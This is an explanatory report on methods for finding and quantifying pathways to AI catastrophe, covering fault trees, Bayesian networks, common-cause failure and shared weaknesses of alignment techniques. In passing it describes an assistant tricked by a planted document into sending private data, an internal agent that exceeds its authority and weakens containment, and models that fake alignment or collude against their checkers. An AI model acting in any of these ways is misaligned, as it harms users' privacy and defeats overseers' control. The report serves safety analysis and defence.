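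*Competence–incompetence analysis* distinguishes two kinds of harm. A system causes harm through competence when it succeeds at something nobody wanted, such as helping to plan an effective attack on a water system. It causes harm through incompetence when it fails at something people did want, as when an agent burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know about maintenance work. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and consider it harder to test for, because there is no specification that the system has failed to meet. Mixed cases are worth examining separately, because an agent that plans very well but understands side effects badly may carry out a harmful plan to the end.

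In *aspect interaction analysis*, assessors take aspects in pairs and check whether the two together open a new pathway, make a known one worse or change its nature. Larger groups can also create pathways. For example, strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access could together support an attack that no two of them would. But 20 aspects make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so beyond pairs the framework relies on known and imagined threats instead of checking every group. This technique would find the second half of the B-and-C combination only if the assessors counted the criminal group as part of the agent's surroundings.

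Once assessors have identified a hazard, they trace its pathway in both directions. Working forwards, they start with an aspect of the system and follow the consequences. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an assistant that looks things up in a store of documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, then sends private data to an outsider. Working backwards, assessors start with the harm and work out what would have to happen to cause it, often with a fault tree.

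Tracing forward from the developer's own model can't find D, or any other pathway that doesn't involve that model. If the team instead works backward from a harm, such as an attacker using AI to shut down a power grid, it soon has to consider where he got the AI. He could have used the hosted service (A), stolen the weights (B) or downloaded someone else's model (D). The developer that missed D may have searched only forward.

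The framework also lists "propagation operators", which are ways harm spreads or grows between steps. One is correlation, where many organisations rely on similar systems that go wrong in the same way. Assessors can apply an operator to an existing pathway to get a new variant. For example, if a faulty update from an internal agent reaches one power company, an assessor applying correlation would check how many others run the same software.

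Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems correct for finding pathways, because a team can return to a shallow entry and study it properly, but a pathway that isn't on the list gets no further attention. Shallow descriptions can cause problems later, though, because they may leave out the step where a barrier could go.

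Assessors rate each scenario for severity on a six-level scale and for likelihood on a nine-level scale, using broad bands because precise figures would be spurious. The report card then shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that an average can't hide the worst scenario, but it doesn't add scenarios together. Reported this way, the four-pathway example would show only pathway A's 2.0% and leave out the other 1.8 percentage points. The framework is therefore better for listing pathways than for judging their total risk.

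Risk experts who reviewed the framework liked its tracing in both directions and its attention to incompetence as well as competence. But the workbook that implements it was still an early version when users first tested it in 2025, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave studies of its coverage to future work, so the case for it currently rests on good reasoning and expert opinion. The researchers also say that its deeper forms take substantial time and expertise, and that no current method can fully deal with unknown risks.

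### How much do the methods find?

Controlled comparisons of safety analysis techniques are rare. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, and knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had done so for software safety requirements. Earlier experiments had mostly compared one kind of fault tree with another, and one of them suggested that fault trees built around components could help staff with little experience. Other researchers had compared STPA with the methods that an aviation standard recommends, using an aircraft's wheel brakes as the example. This literature is about requirements for conventional systems, so it is weak evidence about which method would find the most pathways to an AI catastrophe.

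Two European exercises come closer to showing developers whether different teams find the same things. In the first, from 1988 to 1990, eleven teams analysed a chemical installation (an ammonia store, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects). According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), their results differed greatly, but the organisers couldn't trace the reasons in enough detail.

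The second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those reasons. Seven experienced teams analysed another ammonia store in case studies that CORDIS describes as independent. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and chose their own methods. Markert and colleagues sort these methods into three families: top-down methods that start from an accident and look for its causes, bottom-up methods such as HAZOP and FMEA, and checklists drawn from past accidents and studies.

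The final report, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), found that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important events. This is some evidence that a competent team will find the most important events whatever method it prefers.

There are several reasons not to rely on this finding too heavily. The coordinators didn't publish their detailed comparison of the lists, so the finding is stated only in general terms, without a count of the overlap. Comparing the lists also can't reveal an event that all seven teams missed. A footnote in the report warns against applying the finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards and the measures against them. For someone choosing barriers, that warning matters more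 than the finding itself. An ammonia store is also a fairly easy case, because everyone knows what the dangerous substance is and that the harm starts when it escapes, and the industry has decades of accident records.

The teams agreed much less on how often the events would happen. Six of them estimated frequencies, and for some events the highest estimate was about 10,000 times the lowest. Part of this spread came from differences in what they were analysing. For one pipeline, one team counted 10 metres of pipe, another 50 metres, and the other four between 850 and 1,000 metres. The coordinators then standardised such assumptions and had the teams recalculate. For seven of the eleven common scenarios, the highest estimate was then at most 100 times the lowest. For the other four, it was between about 250 and 14,000 times the lowest.

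The estimates differed most for the arm that connects a road tanker to the plant. One team expected it to break or come loose about once in 480 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years. The team with the higher frequency had divided the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Reliability data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, and it may have been, but the team had also looked for more ways the event could happen. The others may have got lower numbers partly because they counted only the causes with data. An AI developer has hardly any failure data, so it will face this problem on nearly every pathway. It should list causes that lack data and mark their numbers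 as guesses.

The seventh team counted the barriers between normal operation and each accident instead of estimating frequencies, and its ranking differed greatly from the others. The other six teams considered a catastrophic rupture of a road tanker the least likely scenario, while the seventh put it among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the count ignores how strong each barrier is. A developer that ranks its pathways by the number of safeguards on each would make the same mistake.

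### A working procedure

None of this evidence identifies a best method, but it does support using more than one and keeping the teams apart at first. For the invented developer, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Choose at least two unlike methods. HAZOP and FMEA both work from the bottom up, so they don't count as unlike. A HAZOP of the developer's own functions goes well with backward tracing from the harm, which is the one that finds D. STPA is worth adding for C, where people and agents share decisions.
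2. Give each method to a separate team, with the same scope statement and the same documents. The teams don't discuss pathways until both have finished their lists. Otherwise the first confident speaker tends to decide what everybody looks for. At least one person should come from outside the company.
3. Keep the original lists. The overlap between them later helps to estimate how many pathways both teams missed.
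4. Merge the lists without voting. A pathway that only one team found stays in unless someone writes down a good reason to remove it. Two entries count as the same pathway only if the same barriers would stop both.
5. Have both teams go through the merged list together and look for combinations, especially where one team ruled something out because an actor lacked a skill, a tool or access.

The developer should write the rule for stopping before the search begins. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record why they have sampled each aspect enough before they move on, but the criteria vary with the aspect and the information available. That flexibility is understandable in a general framework. In a company with a launch date, it leaves room to decide that the search is finished because the time is up. A stricter rule might read:

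> We stop when we have covered every function, command and type of harm in scope, and two more half-day sessions, each using a method we haven't tried yet, have produced no pathway that needs a new barrier. If we run out of time or money first, we will say so and list what we did not cover.

A session that finds nothing may mean that the list is nearly complete or that the team has run out of ideas with that method, so the extra sessions need new methods. Asking whether a pathway needs a new barrier also keeps trivial variants from prolonging the search. A hundred wordings of a dangerous request to the hosted service may all go through the same filter, but a former employee whose key still works requires a different barrier.

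The rule should also specify when to start again. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest major model updates, newly discovered exploits and fixed review dates as triggers, with a named person responsible for starting the next round. For D, the developer also needs an external trigger, such as the release of a stronger open-weight model.

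## Mapping how events combine into harm

The search gives the invented developer a list of pathways, but the list doesn't show how they overlap. Pathways A, B and D all end with an attack on infrastructure that somebody else defends, so if those defences hold, they block all three. Engineers find connections like this by drawing diagrams, of which the fault tree is probably the best known.

Bell Labs introduced fault trees around 1960 to analyse a ballistic missile, as Ruijters and Stoelinga report in *Fault Tree Analysis*. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early Apollo estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was so low that NASA turned away from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry had fewer doubts, and its US regulator published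 what became the leading guide, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

### Drawing the tree

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm, called the top event, and works back to its immediate causes, then to their causes. Gates connect each event to its causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough to produce the event, while an AND gate means all of them must occur. The analyst stops at basic events, which she can't break down further or doesn't need to.

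The four-pathway example has seven basic events:

| Basic event | Probability per year |
|---|---|
| M: a malicious user tries to get dangerous help from the hosted service | 0.5 |
| S: the hosted safeguards fail | 0.2 |
| T: thieves take the weights and misuse them | 0.04 |
| W: someone misuses a comparable open-weight model | 0.02 |
| O: defences outside the developer fail | 0.2 |
| I: an internal agent exceeds its authority | 0.06 |
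| K: containment fails | 0.1 |

Working back from the catastrophe gives this tree:

- **Catastrophe** (OR)
  - An outside attack succeeds (AND)
    - O
    - An attacker has a capable model to help him (OR)
      - M and S together
      - T
      - W
  - An internal agent causes the harm (AND)
    - I
    - K

The numbers below are based on the assumption that the seven events are independent, so that the hosted safeguards, for example, are no more likely to fail in a year when thieves take the weights. This assumption may well be wrong, because one cause can defeat several barriers at once. This is called common-cause failure, and looking for it is a separate task.

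### Finding the minimal cut sets

A cut set is any set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. A cut set is *minimal* if, when any event is removed, the remaining events are no longer enough to cause the harm. {M, S, T, O} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because T and O are enough on their own.

With a small tree, you can find the minimal cut sets by substitution. Write "+" for OR and "·" for AND, and start at the top:

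1. Catastrophe = (outside attack succeeds) + (internal agent causes the harm)
2. Catastrophe = O · (attacker has a capable model) + I · K
3. Catastrophe = O · (M · S + T + W) + I · K
4. Catastrophe = M · S · O + T · O + W · O + I · K

Each term in the last line is a minimal cut set: {M, S, O} for pathway A, {T, O} for B, {W, O} for D and {I, K} for C. Each pathway has exactly one cut set only because the example is small. If the hosted service had two separate safeguards and an attacker needed to get past only one of them, pathway A would split into two cut sets.

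Analysts usually look at the shortest cut sets first. If a cut set contains only one event, that event alone causes the catastrophe. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe such events as weak links that deserve attention, though the example has none. But length is a poor guide to probability, since {M, S, O} is the longest of the four cut sets and also the most likely, because somebody tries to misuse the service in half of all years. In the ammonia-store exercise, the team that ranked accidents by counting barriers had the same problem.

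### Why the total is 3.65%

Multiplying within each cut set gives the figures that the example started with:

- A: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.0%
- B: 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8%
- C: 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.6%
- D: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%

The pathway probabilities add up to 3.8%, but the exact total has to be calculated by working up the tree. The chance that an attacker has a capable model is one minus the chance that none of the three sources supplies one: 1 − (0.9 × 0.96 × 0.98) = 15.3%. Outside defences then fail a fifth of the time, which gives 3.07%. Adding the internal agent gives 1 − (0.9693 × 0.994) = 3.65%.

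The sum is higher because it counts some years more than once. The outside defences fail in 200 of every 1,000 years, and A, B and D can only run to their end in those 200, so they coincide more often than unconnected pathways would. A and B coincide in 0.8 years out of 1,000, compared with 0.16 for two unconnected pathways with the same probabilities. This overlap also makes the total lower than the 3.75% that four fully independent pathways would give. Although the events are independent, the pathways are not, because three of them share O.

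The difference is small here but large when failures are common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 10%. Their probabilities add up to 100%, which would make the failure certain, but the true probability is 65%.

Counting a shared event as two separate events under an AND gate is a worse mistake. Suppose an analyst writing a safety case counts two layers of protection, each with a 10% chance of failing, and multiplies them to get a 1% chance that both fail. If both layers are the same filter under different names, the true figure is 10%. Ruijters and Stoelinga use the same arithmetic to explain why analysts should check a tree for repeated events before calculating upwards through it.

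### Testing whether a plan reaches every pathway

A plan covers every mapped pathway only if it acts on at least one event in each minimal cut set. If it misses a whole set, the events in that set can still cause the catastrophe as before.

You can find all the smallest plans that pass by swapping the gates, so that every AND becomes an OR and every OR becomes an AND:

(M + S + O) · (T + O) · (W + O) · (I + K)

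Multiplying this out and dropping redundant combinations leaves six. Two are {O, K} and {O, I}. Each of the other four contains T, W, either M or S, and either I or K. Engineers call these combinations minimal path sets, though Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest "minimal prevention sets" as a more descriptive name.

Strengthening outside defences (O) and containment covers all four pathways with two measures. Without O, a plan needs four measures, and one of them has to act on W, the misuse of another company's open-weight model, which the developer can't control. A developer that leaves public infrastructure to others therefore can't cover all four pathways, however much it spends on its own systems.

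The two-measure plan also depends on power and water companies, which run the outside defences. The developer can only help them, perhaps by reporting vulnerabilities or giving their security staff early access to its models, but it can do even less about W.

A plan can act on every cut set without making any of them impossible. Suppose one lowers O from 0.2 to 0.19 and K from 0.1 to 0.095. It passes the test, but the sum falls only from 3.8% to 3.61%. The earlier plan, which cut A, B and C by 90% and left D alone, fails the test but leaves only 0.74%. To rule out a cut set, a measure must reduce the probability of at least one of its events to zero, and few measures can do that.

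The test also depends on what each letter stands for. O, "Defences outside the developer", is one event in the tree but covers thousands of organisations. If a patching programme reaches the large power companies but an attacker with an open-weight model targets a small water utility, the plan has acted on O without protecting the victim. The analyst should then split O into two events and run the test again. The test also cannot cover a pathway that nobody has found, because the tree has no cut set for it. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

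### What the other diagrams can represent

Chin draws a flowchart for each of six catastrophic risks. In the biological one, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and a malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release one. Chin then marks where measures could limit what the tool can do (upstream) or make a pandemic less likely or less severe (downstream). In the cyber chart, measures could apply to the model, the defences and the damage that follows an attack. In the chart for gradual loss of control, where AI displaces human workers until people lose their influence, little can be done upstream because people want the capability that causes the problem.

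These charts are easy to read, and a policy team and a security team could work from the same one. Their main weakness is that when two arrows lead into a box, a reader can't tell whether both events are necessary or either is enough. Misreading "M and S" in the example as "M or S" raises the estimated chance of dangerous help through the hosted service from 10% to 60%. Chin also covers only one scenario for each risk, assigns no probabilities and analyses the six risks separately, while acknowledging that real risks combine. For instance, an AI race might end with an authoritarian regime using AI to attack an autonomous weapons system.

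Several other diagrams are more precise, and they differ in what they can represent:

| Diagram | Alternative causes | Order of events | Outcomes short of the harm | Partial success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Yes | No | No | No |
| Event tree | No | Yes | Yes | With extra branches |
| Bow-tie | Yes | After the central event | Yes | Rarely |
| Attack tree | Yes | No | No | No |
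| Bayesian network | Yes | With a node for each time | Yes | Yes |

An *event tree* works forwards from one starting event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier holds. For pathway A, the starting event is a malicious user's attempt, which happens in 500 years out of 1,000. The hosted safeguards hold in 400 of those years. In another 80 they fail, but the outside defences stop the attack. In the remaining 20, the catastrophe happens.

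Those 80 years don't appear in the fault tree, though they may be the most useful thing for the developer to learn about. They are near misses that the developer can investigate, and there are four for every catastrophe. However, each starting event needs its own event tree, so you would have to compare several trees to notice that A, B and D all depend on O.

A *bow-tie* joins a simplified fault tree of causes, on the left, to an event tree of consequences, on the right, through a central event called the knot. In the example, the knot could be "an attacker has a capable model", at 15.3% a year. The left side shows the three ways an attacker can get one. The right side shows the outside defences and then the emergency response, which can't prevent the attack but may save some of the victims. Bow-ties show managers which barriers come before the central event and which come after. Pathway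 C doesn't pass through this knot, so it needs its own bow-tie.

An *attack tree* has the same gates as a fault tree, but its top event is an attacker's goal. Security engineers often label the lowest events with the money or skill each requires, because an attacker, unlike a failing machine, chooses his route. Suppose the hosted route costs $10,000, running a large open-weight model costs $200,000 and stealing the weights costs $5 million. A gang with $50,000 can afford only the hosted route, while a hostile government can afford all three. Assigning a single probability to each event would hide this difference. Attack trees fit C less well, unless the analyst treats the AI agent as the attacker.

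### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which show that one variable affects the probability of another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe how to turn any fault tree into such a network by making each basic event and each gate a node. The table for an AND gate contains a 1 where all the causes occur and a 0 everywhere else.

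The network becomes more useful than the tree once the analyst replaces some of those ones and zeros, or gives a node more than two states. Take S, the failure of the hosted safeguards. The tree treats it as yes or no, but a model can give away part of a dangerous answer. Suppose the 20% chance of failure consists of a 12% chance that the model answers in part and an 8% chance that it answers in full. Suppose also that outside defences fail against 10% of partly helped attackers and 35% of fully helped ones. Pathway A still comes to 2.0%:

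0.5 × (0.12 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.35) = 0.02

Now the developer trains the model so that it never gives more than a partial answer. Nothing changes in the fault tree, because the safeguards still fail 20% of the time. In the network, the probability of pathway A falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 1.0%. An analyst who used only the tree might have rejected a measure that halves the probability of the largest pathway.

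Bayesian networks also let analysts reason backwards from an outcome. The outside defences have a 20% chance of failing in any given year, but if the catastrophe has happened, the chance that they failed that year is 87%. Analysts can work this out by hand from the fault tree, but Bayesian network software updates the probabilities for every node at once whenever someone enters new evidence.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) apply the method to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or get into a system. Their illustrative network has nodes for attacker factors, such as the AI's command of language, and defender factors, such as email filtering. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also collect evidence that could supply the probabilities. In one experiment they cite,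 people clicked on links in 54% of cases when AI automated the campaign, the same rate as for human experts, and in 12% of cases for traditional attacks. The same study found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

Multiplying the 2.75% of messages that get past the filter by the 54% success rate gives an overall success rate of about 1.5%. The true figure would be higher if the messages that get past the filter are also the most convincing to people. A Bayesian network can represent that link with arrows from message quality to both the filter and the employee. Someone still has to supply the probabilities for these arrows, and Jackson and colleagues say that no standard method exists for deriving them from evaluation results. Their network shows how such a model would look, but it doesn't yet measure the risk of phishing.

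The researchers prefer networks to fault trees partly because a fault tree's structure is static and hard to update as AI systems change. This criticism seems only half fair, because an analyst can put new numbers into a fault tree at any time, and a network's arrows also stay fixed until somebody redraws them. The researchers themselves say that a network's structure needs regular review.

The drawback of a network is the number of probabilities it needs. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Even without arrows, a model with seven events contains 21 pairs that might be linked, and the example assumes that none of them are. In their survey of open problems, Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and the experts at their workshop doubted that extra complexity is worthwhile when data are so poor. A sensible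 compromise is to draw the fault tree first and build a network only for the parts where a yes-or-no event, like S, hides something that could change a decision.

### Is an AI catastrophe one chain or many routes?

AND and OR gates also help clarify a long-running dispute about whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Some writers stress that there are many ways a catastrophe could happen (an OR gate), and others that many conditions would all have to hold for one to happen (an AND gate).

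Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) argues that AI could lead to catastrophe by many routes. An AI might become dangerous through a rapid jump in its abilities or because people gradually hand over power to it. It might escape from its developer, or its owners might release it because that is profitable. Nate Soares argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that things will go well only if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build the AI use it well, and the state of the world allows them to, so failure at any one of these is enough for ruin.

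Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) presents the best-known chain. He gives six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation well enough to be dangerous, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
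| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making unsafe AI that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

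The usual objection to a chain like this is that it commits what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. You can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, even though every step is likely. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so they tend to set the later probabilities too low, and they forget routes that skip a step. Carlsmith discusses this danger and rightly uses conditional probabilities to guard against it, but nobody can be sure that he or anyone else has fully adjusted for it.

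The argument from many routes is open to a similar reply. Soares's requirements for survival also form a chain, and three requirements at 50% each leave a 12.5% chance of survival. A long list of routes may add little if they all depend on the same event. In the four-pathway example, an analyst could add a hundred more ways for an attacker to get a capable model, but if they all also need the outside defences to fail, their combined probability can't exceed 20%, the probability of that failure (O). Similarly, scenarios that all require an AI with dangerous goals can't together be more likely than the existence of such an AI.

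Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that any fault tree can be converted into a success tree, which shows how to avoid the harm. The conversion swaps the AND and OR gates. For example, "catastrophe requires all six of these events" is the same claim as "avoiding any one of these six events prevents catastrophe." Choosing one form over the other therefore settles little. The disagreement is about how likely each event is, given the others, and whether each is necessary.

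The second of these is easier to investigate. For each premise, an analyst can look for a route to the catastrophe that doesn't need it, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did with stealth and situational awareness. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI. But someone might build a power-seeking AI on purpose, even if safe AI were easy to build. That route belongs beside his chain, under an OR gate, and its probability adds to his 5%. Carlsmith limited his report to AI that seeks power against its designers' intentions, so his numbers, if right, give a minimum for the probability of catastrophe from AI of any kind.

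Sotala's alternatives help with the same check. He points out that an AI's owners may release it willingly. The invented developer could apply this to pathway C, where managers might give an agent full internet access because it works faster that way. If K counts only technical failures as containment failures, the tree is missing a cut set. The developer should either define K to include such decisions or add a new event for them.

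Chin notes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover rarely describe the physical steps, because they treat disaster as the default once a superintelligent AI exists. People who accept that argument have little reason to map the later steps, and Chin's mitigation for this scenario consists mostly of halting development in time. A fault tree is a good way for people who doubt the argument to ask for the steps.

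### Loops, timing and people who adapt

In their standard form, none of these diagrams can contain a loop. Suppose the developer lets an internal agent maintain the software that contains its other agents. If that agent exceeds its authority (I), containment gets weaker (K), and then more agents can exceed theirs (I again). A tree can show only one direction of this loop. In a Bayesian network, the analyst can represent the loop by using separate nodes for each day or week, but the network grows quickly.

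Feedback loops can cause enormous harm without any part breaking. Chin's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. One very large sell order set off automated trading programs, whose selling pushed prices down further. The crash briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion in value, and a list of faulty components would have been little help in predicting it.

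Timing causes errors that are harder to notice. For example, outside defences might fail in March and operators might repair them in April, before thieves first use the stolen weights in July. Both T and O occurred that year, so a fault tree with yearly events would count a catastrophe, even though the defences were working when the attack came. The analyst can avoid this by defining O as defences failing *when someone attacks them*.

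Sometimes the order of failures decides the outcome. Suppose a backup monitor takes over when the main one breaks. If the switch between them fails before the main monitor does, the agents run unwatched, but if it fails after the backup has taken over, monitoring continues. An ordinary fault tree treats both cases alike. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe *dynamic fault trees*, an extension that can represent spare parts and similar arrangements.

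Attackers and defenders also change their behaviour, sometimes in the middle of an attack. The tree holds M at 0.5 whatever happens to S, yet people will probably try more often once they hear that the safeguards are weak. It also holds W at 0.02 however many users the developer turns away. Jackson and colleagues' survey describes most current risk models as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. Modellers could add the defenders' responses directly or simulate each actor separately, but both approaches need many more uncertain numbers. They could instead keep the model simple and update it often, though participants in the workshop worried that the field lacks the resources even for that. A developer with a small team would probably do better to redraw a seven-event tree after every major release than to build a simulation that it can't keep up to date.

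## Checking for shared failures and links between pathways

The invented developer's total of 3.65% a year depends on the seven basic events in its fault tree being independent. They aren't independent if one cause defeats several barriers at once, or if one pathway makes another more likely. An analyst has to search for both, because a fault tree contains only the connections that somebody has drawn. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler models of cybersecurity risk often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

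### Barriers that fail together

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the power grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high, more than twice the height the operator had prepared for, flooded the site and left only one of the plant's 13 generators working. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. If the generators had failed independently, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 85 billion.

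The flood at Fukushima led to a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several barriers. That cause can be hard to spot in advance, even when the barriers look separate. Two of the generators at Fukushima stayed dry, but the water flooded the electrical panels that carried their power.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify shared failures. Beta (β) is the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause common to the whole group. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, the model assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails.

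Take three barriers that each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. Now suppose β is 0.1, so that a tenth of each barrier's failures are shared:

- The common cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and defeats all three barriers.
- Each barrier also fails separately in about 9% of cases, and all three do so at once in 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.07%.

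The total is about 1.07%, nearly 11 times the figure for independent barriers. A fourth barrier of the same kind would lower it only to 1.01%, and no number of extra barriers could bring it below 1%. Making the barriers different enough to halve β would lower it to 0.59%, a far larger reduction than a fourth barrier would give.

The model is crude, because a real cause may defeat only two barriers out of three. More elaborate models give separate probabilities for two, three or more failures at once, but they need more data, and an AI developer will mostly have to guess even β. The nuclear industry has led this work. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the industry's first guideline to 1975.

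Barriers can also fail together when nothing is broken, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose three filters each miss 1% of easy cases and 91% of hard ones, and that one case in ten is hard. Each filter then misses 10% of cases overall. But about 7.5% of cases get past all three, rather than the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent, because the filters tend to miss the same hard cases. This can happen even if separate teams built the filters without communicating.

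### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program and letting the results vote. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. (Leveson is the engineer who later helped to develop STPA.)

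Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more tests and compared the answers with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

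Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of the tests right. But the programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, a conclusion Ganssle quotes on his blog. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

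Some supporters of the method criticised the result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements. The result does call for some caution, because the experiment used a single problem and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. A vote among several programs may still help, but the experiment shows that you can't calculate the benefit by multiplying their failure rates.

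Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. If an AI developer gives two teams the same data and the same base model, the teams probably won't produce independent filters.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found something similar in checks that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action can go ahead. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

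One of the AI judges and a set of fixed rules did much better as a pair. The rules missed 13.4% and the judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. The rules' measured miss rate may be too low, because some of the test actions had also been used to tune them. The test also had no attacker adapting to the checks, and the results could be quite different against someone trying to defeat both.

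### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Alignment techniques are meant to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. If one technique isn't reliable enough, a developer can combine several. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this helps little if the same conditions cause them all to fail.

They compared seven techniques against seven such conditions:

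- Cost: the technique takes so much money or performance that developers won't use it.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in its training, a model begins to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people instead.
- Spillover: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
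- Checking: judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In this table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
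| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

(Dung and Mai's text is more pessimistic than their own table about Scientist AI under "capability" and about iterated amplification under "deception" and "collusion". Those entries therefore read "unclear".)

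Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, but it fails when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI that follows written principles, which adds the danger that the rater and the model collude. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The aim is for the stronger model to learn the right lesson from imperfect guidance, but a sudden jump in capability could make it too capable for the supervisor to train this way.

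These techniques take little extra work because they fit the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses. Even if a developer used all of them, a model that had learned to deceive early in training might get past every one.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Either debater may expose the other's deception, unless they collude. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then adjusts them. It doesn't need anyone to judge the model's answers, but a model that became deceptive early might fool it. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these techniques, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail because of problems with generalisation. Dung and Mai also know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general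 system.

Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one. Both avoid many of the weaknesses of cheaper techniques. But a Scientist AI would probably be less capable than its competitors for some time, and iterated amplification needs a lot of human labour, so companies have good reasons not to use either.

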